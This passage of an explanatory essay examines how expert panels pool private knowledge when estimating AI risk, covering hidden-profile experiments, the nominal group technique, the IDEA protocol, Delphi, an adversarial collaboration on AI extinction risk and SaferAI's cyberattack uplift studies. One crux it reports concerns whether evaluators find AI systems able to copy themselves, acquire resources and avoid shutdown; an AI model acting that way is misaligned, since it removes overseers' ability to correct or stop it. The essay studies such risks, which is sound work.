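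best option: 0.44 × 9 − 0.76 × 3 ≈ 1.7

wrong option: 0.76 × 6 − 0.44 × 6 ≈ 1.9

In free discussion, the figures would be 1.4 and 1.9. Advocacy brought the two options closer together, but the wrong one still looked slightly better.

The groups also seem to have made little use of the facts they heard. In the hidden profiles, members' initial preferences predicted the group's choice, but the proportion of unshared facts mentioned did not. All three members began with the same wrong preference in 76 per cent of cases. Across all decisions, when a majority favoured one option beforehand, the group chose it 91 per cent of the time. None of these groups found a right answer that no member had initially preferred, whereas 14 groups in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study did.

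The two experiments used different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that real disagreement is better than acting. Real disagreement may plausibly work better because people who defend an assigned option for three minutes can go back to their own opinion afterwards, whereas people who really disagree have to resolve their differences before they can reach a unanimous decision. With only 14 groups in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

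A devil's advocate is someone assigned to criticise whatever the group favours. Many older experiments found that using one, or a similar technique, improved decisions, but Greitemeyer and colleagues note that everyone in the typical experiment had received the same information. The technique may therefore help people think harder about facts they all have without helping them pool facts that only some of them have.

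Results from hidden profiles are less clear. In *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) describe a 2013 experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but reported more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues caution that an effect from that research appeared in a subset of only 25 groups. They also cite a 2015 review that found that devil's advocates, structured discussion and training in such techniques did not robustly improve decisions. In their own experiment, board members with a discussion procedure talked longer than those without one (12.6 minutes compared with 10.1) but did not make better decisions.

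On the panel of nine, a devil's advocate could ask why the risk might be higher than 60 per cent. The question might prompt the specialist to describe her test, but if she stays silent, the advocate can't describe it for her.

### What the facilitator asks for and repeats

A facilitator can ask the panel to exchange facts before opinions. Nicholson and colleagues report that in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's work, 40 per cent of groups that did so solved a hidden profile, compared with 7 per cent of groups that exchanged preferences first. But Greitemeyer and colleagues list several experiments in which telling groups to collect all the information before stating preferences did not reduce the bias towards shared facts. Both results could be right if the order mainly affects how carefully people listen rather than how many unshared facts come up.

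Nicholson and colleagues review other measures and add one of their own, in which groups imagine that their decision has turned out badly, explain why and consider how to fix it.

| Measure | Better exchange of information? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the group accountable to outsiders | No | No |
| Training members to watch for information | Yes | No |
| Making the group rank every option | Yes | Yes |
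| Imagining that the decision has failed | Yes | Yes |

The two measures that improved decisions may have worked because they made groups return to possibilities they had dismissed. A facilitator could adapt the last one by asking the nine specialists to imagine that the system has broken into far more companies than they predicted, and to explain what they missed. That question might lead them to the replica test. The facilitator should also ask what could have made their estimate too high, or the exercise could push the panel towards alarm.

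Mentioning unshared facts seems to matter more than discussing them at length. Nicholson and colleagues report that in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis of 65 studies, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with the proportion of unique information that groups pooled, but at only 0.25 with the proportion of discussion they devoted to unique information. A facilitator with little time might therefore do better to ask every member for something new than to spend half an hour on one person's finding.

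Some repetition is still useful, because listeners easily forget a fact they have heard only once. The leaders of the medical teams in Larson and colleagues' study repeated information late in the discussion. A facilitator can do the same by repeating the specialist's result just before the panel gives its final estimates.

But facilitators should be careful with their own opinions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an experiment on groups whose leader had information favouring a wrong option. These groups made better decisions when the leader encouraged participation than when the leader was directive. An article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* recommends assigning a leader, telling members their expert roles and allowing plenty of time. The board members' experience suggests that a procedure and a few extra minutes are not enough.

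The facilitator usually also oversees the written record. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites research showing that when groups summarise their own discussions, they are more likely to include facts that were widely known beforehand than facts that only one member knew. Even if the specialist describes her test to the whole panel, the minutes might omit it. A note-taker could prevent this by recording each new fact as it comes up, who contributed it, and how the others responded.

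### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who had thought about AI risk discuss it at length, a situation the hidden-profile experiments don't cover. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

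Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All had previously put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which the population or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

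The participants had far more time than any group in the laboratory. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could change their minds about the long-term risk. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. Moderators led about 35 of the calls, started forum discussions on the main disagreements, and stepped in when exchanges became hostile.

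| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were increasingly responding to AI risk, which they could have observed without joining the project. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

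The concerned group's final median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. By Bayes' rule, to reach 20 per cent, a sceptic at 0.12 per cent would need almost five independent findings that each tripled the odds.

Small changes of mind are common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

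### Missing facts or different readings

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to name the best arguments on both sides, most of the answers matched, which is some evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the remaining gap. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing every human as a reason to think the risk low, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend as a reason to think it high. But the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival would itself require many things to go right, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

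Another explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the researchers asked for conditional forecasts on 33 possible cruxes. Each participant estimated how likely an event was by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it occurred. If the groups disagreed mainly about whether the event would happen, they should give similar estimates of catastrophe once both assumed that it had.

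One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

This doesn't prove that new facts would have little effect. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a 10 per cent chance of moving to 1 per cent or above, so the expected change has to be small, even if an alarming discovery could change that person's mind a great deal. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so the answers don't show what effect several discoveries would have together.

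The larger disagreements were about how to interpret what both sides already knew. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

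The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species had died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

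One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is strong evidence the argument is weak. This would be a good reason to lower the concerned group's estimates if the records came from similar questions. But Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence of skill in this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions resolved within two years. Nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes many decades ahead.

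The project is a weak test of whether discussion brings out unshared information, because the organisers didn't record which facts each person knew beforehand and had no comparison group that made forecasts without discussion. It is better evidence that people often understand an opponent's argument without accepting it. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, so the specialist's replica test might have persuaded them more than another theoretical argument would, if she was allowed to describe it.

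The project recorded minority views well. The researchers published the two groups' forecasts separately, along with each participant's forecast and reasons for changing it, under an alias. If they had reported only the mean of all 22 final forecasts, about 12 per cent, readers wouldn't have known that every sceptic was at 2 per cent or below, or that one concerned participant was at 55 per cent.

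## The nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol

In an open discussion, the laboratory specialist has to decide whether and when to mention her test. In the nominal group technique, all nine members write before anyone talks, and the leader then calls on each of them in turn. Delbecq and Van de Ven developed the technique at the University of Wisconsin. *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports that they had reviewed research on ordinary discussion groups and on "nominal" groups, so called because their members don't talk freely and are a group in name only. They concluded that a mixture of the two should work better than either.

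The IDEA protocol follows similar steps, but participants give numerical estimates with ranges. SaferAI used it with human experts in two studies published in 2025. For the smaller study, the researchers published every estimate in their analysis, so anyone can check how the experts changed their minds.

### What each step can fix

Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, lists four steps: generating ideas, recording them, discussing them and voting on them.

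Members start by writing down their ideas in silence. An expert who knows an unusual fact doesn't have to remember it while others talk, and she hasn't yet heard confident colleagues who might discourage her from mentioning it. This should raise p, the chance in the sampling formula that someone mentions a fact they know. How much it rises probably depends on what the organiser asks. Asking "What do you know about this step that others may not?" is more likely to bring out the replica test than asking "What are the main risks?"

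The leader then goes round the table. Each member reads out one item at a time, and the leader writes it where everyone can see it. This counteracts the tendency to repeat shared facts. All nine specialists may have the public benchmark scores on their lists, but the scores take up only one line on the board, the same as the replica test. A junior member doesn't have to interrupt anyone to get a turn. Members may also add ideas that build on earlier ones, which helps when facts matter only in combination. The village leader who knew about the supply truck might see why it mattered after someone else read out the fact about the fire. The rounds have to continue until the lists are empty, because a single round would put only the item each person thought of first on the board.

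Next, the group discusses the items one by one to clarify and evaluate them. The leader keeps the discussion relevant and stops anyone from dominating it. Because the replica test is a separate item, members hear about it a second time and can ask whether the replica networks had their alarms switched on. This step does less to counter the bias that Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found in people who had already read everything, since the other eight members can still give the test too little weight after discussing it.

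Finally, members vote on or rate the items in private, and a formula combines their answers. The specialist can stay at 90 per cent without having to defend herself again. But privacy doesn't remove all social influence. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the final vote.

A vote can also remove a fact from the record. Suppose each of the nine members gives five points to the most important item on the board, four to the next, and so on down to one. If the specialist puts her test first and nobody else puts it in their top five, the test gets 5 of the 135 points. A report that listed only the top-ranked items would leave it out. The organiser should therefore keep the whole list from the board, with the name or role of whoever contributed each item.

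The technique has a more serious problem when a panel uses it to estimate probabilities. In the version Seaver describes, members silently write down their judgements, present them without discussion, discuss them, and reconsider them alone, and then a formula combines the results. The meeting therefore opens with everyone announcing a number. That is close to exchanging preferences before discussion, which made groups much less likely to solve a hidden profile in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments.

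An organiser could avoid this by having members write down facts and read them out, and asking for estimates only once all the facts are on the board. But then nobody would know what each expert thought before hearing the others. Collecting the first estimates privately and reading only the facts aloud would preserve that information, though it might not solve the problem, because students in Faulmüller and colleagues' study did badly after stating a preference based on partial information, even though they had no group to persuade.

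### Popular with members, but not clearly more accurate

Much of the early support for the technique came from tasks without a right answer. In a 1974 study by Van de Ven and Delbecq, groups using the nominal technique or Delphi produced more ideas than groups in open discussion, and the nominal groups were the most satisfied. *Focus versus nominal group interviews* reported a similar result from market research. Groups of five, seven or ten people suggested improvements to a service, and the nominal groups suggested significantly more than the focus groups. A longer list is useful to a panel trying to think of every way an attack might happen, but it doesn't show that the panel's probability estimates are any better.

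Seaver reviews three experiments that compared group procedures, with conflicting results. Gustafson and colleagues, who included Delbecq, asked groups how much more likely a person of a given height was to be a man than a woman. The nominal groups came closest to the truth and the Delphi groups were furthest from it. Gough found that nominal groups also did best, but only slightly, on general-knowledge questions. Fischer asked for the chances that a new student's grades would fall into each of four ranges, and found almost no difference between procedures.

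Fischer thought the choice of measure explained much of the conflict. Gustafson's team scored ratios, and a large difference between ratios can become a small one between probabilities. For example, odds of 20 to 1 and 40 to 1 correspond to probabilities of 95.2 and 97.6 per cent. The choice also matters for rare disasters, because yearly risks of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent look almost identical on a scale from 0 to 100, but the second implies twice the expected harm.

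Seaver then ran his own comparison with groups of four, mostly graduate students and their friends. Ten groups answered 100 questions with two possible answers each, using a different procedure for each set of 20. For every question, members chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. They always answered alone before any interaction.

Seaver scored the probabilities with a rule that rewards honest reporting. Under this rule, someone who is always certain and always right scores 1, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.5. The table shows the scores of the groups' simple averages, and its last row shows the scores of the answers that consensus groups agreed on.

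| Procedure | Score | Average probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.562 | 55.2% |
| Delphi | 0.573 | 60.5% |
| Estimates and reasons read out, no open discussion | 0.565 | 59.4% |
| Nominal group technique | 0.599 | 62.7% |
| Discussion to consensus, members' average | 0.572 | 62.6% |
| Discussion to consensus, agreed answer | 0.556 | 63.5% |

The nominal groups scored highest, but the differences between procedures were not statistically significant. Interaction did make the groups' probabilities more extreme and less well calibrated, meaning that they matched the actual frequency of right answers less closely. Seaver concluded that a simple average of the probabilities given by people who never talk to each other may often be good enough.

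Boje and Murnighan (1978) got a worse result for the nominal technique in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*. They asked 324 undergraduates to estimate quantities such as the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. Nominal groups of three, seven or eleven read out their estimates, each with one supporting fact or reason, discussed them briefly, and estimated again. Delphi groups exchanged the same kind of information in writing, and other students worked alone.

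Group size did not significantly affect accuracy, but the nominal groups' averages were significantly further from the truth than those of either the Delphi groups or the students who worked alone. Yet members of the nominal groups gave their procedure the best ratings overall for effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom to contribute. These ratings were a poor guide to how well the groups had done, as was the Dutch board members' confidence in their decisions.

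Boje and Murnighan noticed that some students tried to sway their groups by mentioning relevant experience, such as an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. This is a realistic form of unshared information, because nobody had assigned it to them. But a student who has taken an astronomy course can still misremember the size of Jupiter, and the others can't check. Boje and Murnighan suspected that the members with the least accurate estimates sometimes had the most influence.

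None of these experiments used a hidden profile. Seaver's questions and the puzzle about Jupiter let people pool what they happened to know, but the researchers had no list of who knew what. They could measure whether a group got closer to the truth, but not whether it had missed a fact that one member held. Neither the good results nor the poor ones therefore prove whether the nominal technique brings out such facts.

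### Preparing alone and filling in the board

The closest tests with hidden profiles used only parts of the technique or a broader package. In *Overcoming Groupthink Bias with Groupware* (Boyle, Wolfe and Kimble, 1997), groups of four judged three invented companies bidding for a military contract. The best company, Starlight, met eight of ten criteria, and the worst, Franklin, met five. Every member knew Franklin's five strengths and Starlight's two weaknesses, but each knew only two of Starlight's strengths. Franklin therefore looked better to each member than it really was.

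Members of some groups had time to work on the problem alone before they met. Some groups also used software that combined everyone's information on a single screen, as the leader's board does in a nominal group. Groups whose members prepared alone but had no such screen usually failed. Boyle and colleagues had predicted this, because working alone first could strengthen the misleading impression that members got from their own sheets.

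On this evidence, silent writing could do harm if the group skips the round of reporting or cuts it short. The experiment was fairly small, with 48 groups across five conditions, and the benefit of the screen by itself did not reach statistical significance. The task also made the screen unusually helpful, because every criterion counted equally and the group only had to count the facts once they were displayed. A panel with the replica test and the benchmark scores on a board would still have to decide how much each one should affect the estimate.

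In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan had more success with a package of techniques drawn from earlier research. She tested it on 44 groups of four, who played the managers of a film studio in a hidden-profile exercise. Groups that received the intervention shared more unique information and made significantly better decisions than the others. The unique facts given to one particular member helped to account for the improvement, so some private facts mattered more than others. Donovan compared the whole package with no intervention, so her study can't show which techniques caused the improvement.

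### How IDEA works

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts read the material and make a private estimate, then see one another's estimates and discuss them. Each then makes a second private estimate, and a formula combines the results. Organisers can do all of this remotely. Murray and colleagues note that the protocol has been used in environmental risk assessment and political science.

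The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. Experts don't have to agree at the end. Someone with an unusual fact therefore faces less pressure to disregard it, and the group has less reason to negotiate a compromise estimate.

In its full form, the protocol asks four things about each quantity:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
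- the best guess
- how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

For the break-in step, the specialist might give a best guess of 90 per cent and a range of 87 to 97, with 80 per cent confidence. A colleague who knows only the benchmark scores might give a best guess of 60 and a range of 30 to 85, with the same confidence. Their best guesses differ by 30 points, and the colleague's wider range shows that he or she is much less sure of the 60.

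Many other methods fix the confidence level and ask experts for a matching range, such as one they are 90 per cent certain contains the truth. In IDEA, experts choose the range first and then state how confident they are that it contains the truth. Murray and colleagues cite the protocol's practical guide, by Hemming and colleagues, for the view that this reduces biases in how experts judge their own certainty. The four answers don't include the experts' evidence, so a panel also needs their written reasons.

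Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that IDEA's discussion improves accuracy. How much this should reassure an organiser depends on the comparison, because discussion can make each expert more accurate while adding little to what averaging their first estimates would achieve. In Seaver's experiment, individuals' average score improved from 0.494 before interaction to 0.541 after it, but averaging the members' first estimates gave a score of 0.562.

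Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than information sharing. If an expert has misread the question and a colleague corrects her, her answer improves even though nobody has shared evidence about the risk. Only an experiment that tracks what each expert knew beforehand could separate this benefit from that of pooling private facts.

Seaver's version of the nominal technique has nearly the same sequence as IDEA, so his results and Boje and Murnighan's are relevant to both. The worry about announcing numbers first also applies to IDEA, because its experts see each other's estimates before they start talking. But a panel can also learn from widely differing estimates that it has something to discuss, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups with real disagreements talked longer and did better. Nobody knows which effect is stronger on a panel of AI risk experts.

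### Fifteen minutes for each puzzle

For SaferAI's smaller study, the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and nine attended, but two left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the team later excluded two people for misreading the question. The published table contains five complete sets of answers and two that stop after the second task, presumably from the people who left early.

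The questions used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The researchers measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, and chose five with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each of the five, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating malware with an AI system that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, compared with a 25 per cent chance without AI.

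The experts worked in two groups. Members of the same organisation went into different groups, and each group had people from the public and private sectors. This was sensible, since colleagues probably know many of the same things. Each task took 15 minutes:

1. For 7.5 minutes, the experts read a description of the puzzle and entered an estimate with a short reason. They gave a single probability, not IDEA's four-part answer.
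2. For 5 minutes, they looked at the estimates of others in their group and discussed them with a moderator.
3. For 2.5 minutes, they revised their estimates.

With four or five people in a group, each had little more than a minute to speak. The specialist would have had to describe her replica test, explain why it mattered and answer questions in that time.

The group averages below come from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published. Figures are percentages, and each gap is group A's average minus group B's, in percentage points. Group A has four members and group B has three in the first two rows, after which group A has three and group B has two.

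| Hardest puzzle solved (fastest human team) | A before | A after | B before | B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 min) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.8 | 27.0 | −11.8 | 1.3 |
| Network Tools (42 min) | 43.0 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Unbreakable (123 min) | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 min) | 51.7 | 58.3 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
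| Frog WAF (330 min) | 70.0 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 33.7 |

One person caused the odd result in the first row. A member of group B wrote 75 per cent for the easiest puzzle, while the other two wrote 25 and 25.5. After five minutes of discussion, the same person wrote 30. Without that person's answers, group B's average would have been about 25 both before and after the discussion.

A drop from 75 to 30 looks like the correction of a misunderstanding, which is one purpose of IDEA's discussion, but it could also be a dissenter giving way to the majority. This expert gave no written reason for the 75, and the form had no place to explain the 30, so readers of the table can't tell which happened.

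Discussion brought the groups slightly closer together on the second and third puzzles but moved them apart on the fourth. Group A's members went from 55, 40 and 60 per cent to 60, 55 and 60, while group B's went from 35 and 32 to 33 and 33. The five experts had been spread fairly evenly between 32 and 60, but they converged within their groups and ended up in two clusters 22 points apart.

The groups disagreed widely about the hardest puzzle even before they discussed it. These "before" estimates were no longer independent, because each group had already talked through four similar questions. One member of group B explained a first estimate with reasoning from the group's earlier discussion, writing that he or she should ask "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" and pay less attention to how hard it was.

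### Five people in two groups

These numbers are too few to show that discussion caused the split. Most of the widening on the fourth puzzle comes from one member of group A, who moved from 40 to 55. If that person had stayed at 40, the gap would have grown only from 18 to 20 points.

The groups might also have differed from the start. Suppose an organiser divides five experts at random into a group of three and a group of two. There are ten ways to do this. One puts the two lowest estimates together and another puts the two highest together, so there is a one in five chance that every estimate in one group will be higher than every estimate in the other, even if discussion has no effect.

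Discussion also makes it harder to say how uncertain the combined answer is, because people who have spent an hour persuading each other no longer give independent estimates. The five final estimates for the hardest puzzle average 58 per cent. If they were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 81 per cent. If each group is instead treated as a single opinion, there are only two data points, and the same method gives an interval wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100.

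No expert was within 11 points of that 58 per cent. In a multiplicative model, group A's final average implies expected harm 2.9 times as high as without AI, and group B's implies 1.5 times. The most useful result is that the panel held two quite different views, which a reader who saw only the combined average would miss.

Murray and colleagues report the reasoning of both groups. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder puzzles came close to the complications of real malware. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work.

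But group B never got to make this reply to group A, because the experts discussed the puzzles only within their own groups. Murray and colleagues describe no exchange between the groups before the final estimates. Five more minutes per puzzle, or one joint session at the end, would have let each group hear the other's argument.

That may not have settled the matter, because both groups had read the same descriptions of the puzzles and disagreed mainly about what a solved puzzle implies for real crime. Hidden-profile experiments are less informative about such differences of interpretation. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come more from not knowing which measurements are meaningful than from a lack of measurements.

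Some of the disagreement did rest on facts that one expert could have told another, such as how skilled a typical criminal group is and how many such groups can build the software that a language model needs to work well. A member of group A said they had seen fairly capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid the kind of firewall in the hardest puzzle. A member of group B wrote that building tools around language models "is still hard". Both remarks drew on experience that the other group may have lacked.

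The experts may also have been answering slightly different questions. They asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle every time or only once. If the two groups settled on different assumptions, part of the gap between their estimates came from those assumptions rather than from disagreement about the risk. Some participants also felt pulled towards a higher number with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. That would exaggerate the rise from the first puzzle to the last, but it wouldn't explain why one group's estimates rose so much further than the other's.

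One advantage of the separate groups was that they let readers see that the answer may depend on who was in the room. If all the experts had talked together, they might have converged on one of the two views, and the published range would have looked reassuringly narrow. An organiser could keep this advantage by having the groups discuss separately, record their estimates, exchange reasons and then estimate again.

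Written reasons were split much less evenly between the groups than the published summary suggests. In the table, group A's members gave reasons for 16 of their 17 first estimates. Group B's members gave reasons for 3 of their 12, all written by the same person. Group B made most of its arguments aloud, and they survive because the researchers wrote them down. Nobody gave a written reason for a revised estimate, so the expert who moved from 40 to 55 on the fourth puzzle did not explain in writing which argument was persuasive.

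### Nine specialists and fifty questions

The larger study, published in December 2025, used both a human panel and simulated experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part judged the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. People with confidential knowledge may have been more likely to decline, which would have kept their evidence from the panel.

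This time the experts worked alone and in writing, at their own pace, and gave IDEA's four-part answer with reasons. They then discussed each other's estimates and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters. After leaving the workshop, they wrote their final estimates. An expert who remembered a relevant test the next morning could still use it, but the others wouldn't hear about it unless the organiser passed it on.

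The longer process meant more work for the experts. Murray and colleagues count ten factors in this attack and five levels of AI ability for each, which makes 50 questions. With four numbers and a written reason per question, a complete set of answers would contain 200 numbers and 50 reasons, and the experts would have to go through it twice. The researchers say a process of this kind takes weeks or months. For one factor, one expert gave the same estimate at all five levels. The expert may have carefully judged that AI makes no difference there, or may have been tired, and a written reason is the best way to tell.

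To reduce the work, the researchers didn't ask about any step that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success without AI. In the ransomware model, this rule covers exploring the network, collecting data, keeping remote control and taking the data out. Improving any one of these steps can't raise the total by much, since even certainty would multiply an 85 per cent chance by less than 1.2. Together they matter more:

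1 / (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 1.71

If AI made all four steps certain to succeed, expected harm would rise by 71 per cent. An expert who knew of a system that could do this would have had no question that allowed them to report it.

The researchers combined the answers by simulation. In each run, they picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. One dissenter on a panel of nine therefore supplies about a ninth of the runs, and her view remains visible as a separate part of the results. In the simulated totals, the average harm was higher than the harm in at least three quarters of the runs. A few very high estimates or very wide ranges can produce this pattern, and reporting only the median would have hidden it.

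### A score that penalises private knowledge

Murray and colleagues check whether experts give wider ranges when their best guesses are further from the group's average. They call this check "coherence to consensus". Each expert's score is the rank correlation, across all their answers, between that distance and the width of the range. A score of 1 means the range always gets wider as the distance grows, and 0 means there is no such tendency. The nine specialists scored between 0.08 (almost no tendency) and 0.8 (a strong one).

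The score is a sensible test only if everyone has the same information, which Murray and colleagues explicitly assume. Someone who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues has probably made a mistake and should widen her range.

A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the laboratory specialist answers five questions, and on four of them she knows only what everyone knows. Her best guesses on those four are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points from the average, and her ranges are 12, 20, 25 and 30 points wide, so her score on them is 1. The fifth question is about the break-in step. Because of the replica test, her best guess there is 27 points above the average and her range is only 10 points wide. Her largest deviation now goes with her narrowest range, and her score over all five questions falls to 0.

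In a strict hidden profile, the score can mislead in the opposite direction. The four experts with private findings about biological weapons would each estimate 25 per cent. Because each estimate would match the average, the experts could use this reasoning to justify narrow ranges, even though their pooled evidence supports 90 per cent.

Giving an expert less weight because of a low score would therefore be a mistake. The score would be more useful before the workshop, when the facilitator has the first written estimates and can still ask why an expert is unusually confident in an estimate far from the others. The expert may be overconfident, or may have watched a test that nobody else has seen.

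## Delphi

In a Delphi study, the laboratory specialist can communicate with her eight colleagues only through the organiser's questionnaires. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experts in the original study estimated bomb requirements, and a chart on the website Sustainability Methods shows their estimates converging from round to round.

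Agreement was therefore part of the aim from the beginning. But a panel can agree either because its members have pooled their evidence or because they have moved towards the average. The difference matters a great deal when only one member holds an important fact.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists three features of the Delphi method: anonymous answers, feedback between rounds (usually a statistical summary), and a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) counts repeated rounds as a fourth feature and says the feedback can consist of individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. The type of feedback largely determines whether a fact known to only one expert can reach the others.

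### What anonymity hides

Anonymity removes some of the social pressure that keeps people quiet. A junior researcher can report an awkward result without a senior colleague knowing who sent it, and nobody can dismiss the result because of the sender's rank.

But anonymity also hides who has direct knowledge. Groups in the murder-mystery experiment mentioned more of their unshared clues when everyone knew who had them. In a Delphi panel, the specialist's colleagues might read that a system broke into eleven of twelve replica networks without knowing whether the writer watched the test or heard about it at a conference.

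Panellists also can't tell how many sources they have. If three anonymous comments mention a test on replica networks, there may have been three tests, or one test that three people know about. Only the organiser knows who wrote each comment, so only the organiser can find out. A label such as "from a panellist who watched the test" would give the others the information they need about the writer without naming her.

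Delphi does have an advantage for experts with confidential results. In a live discussion, an expert has to decide on the spot what she is free to mention. If a Delphi study leaves a month between rounds, she has time to ask the developer for permission. The organiser can also remove a dangerous detail from her comment before passing it on.

### A fact, a question and no answer

Repeated rounds give an expert several chances to mention a fact. If she has a 30 per cent chance of writing it down in any one round, the sampling formula gives a 51 per cent chance that she will write it down by the end of the second. That is probably too high, because someone who saw no reason to mention a fact in the first round may see none in the next. But other people's comments can supply a reason, just as news of the fire made the village leader's fact about the supply truck important.

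A comment in the last round comes too late to influence anyone, since nobody else on the panel reads it before giving a final estimate. In a three-round study, the replica test might travel like this:

1. In the first round, the specialist writes that the system broke into eleven of twelve networks.
2. In the second, a colleague reads her comment and asks whether the networks had their alarms switched on.
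3. In the third, she reads the question and answers it, while everyone gives their final estimates.

The colleague never sees the answer, which would have taken a minute to give in a meeting. A fourth round would solve this, as long as she gave her reasons in the first round.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The organiser invites anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, to defend that answer or reconsider it. There is no range until the first answers are in, so the defences can't begin before the second questionnaire. Even with four questionnaires, the answer to the colleague's question would therefore come one round too late.

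Still, this rule probably helps a lone expert more than anything else in the early method. On the panel of nine, eight answers of 60 per cent and one of 90 give an interquartile range that begins and ends at 60, so the organiser would ask the specialist to explain her answer. In an open discussion, she might never mention her test. But explaining takes effort, and she can avoid it by typing a lower number. Her colleagues don't have to justify their 60s, even if their reasons are weaker than hers.

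The rule of asking only experts outside the interquartile range for their reasons fails completely in a strict hidden profile. In the earlier example, four experts each had a private finding about biological weapons and each estimated 25 per cent, although their pooled evidence supported 90 per cent. Because their estimates are identical, none falls outside the range, and the organiser asks none of them for reasons. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues explain in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023) that Delphi rounds may continue until the answers change little or not at all. This panel could therefore stop after its second round with all four experts still at 25 per cent. To prevent this, the organiser has to ask everyone for reasons in the first round, however similar their estimates are.

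### Agreement without new evidence

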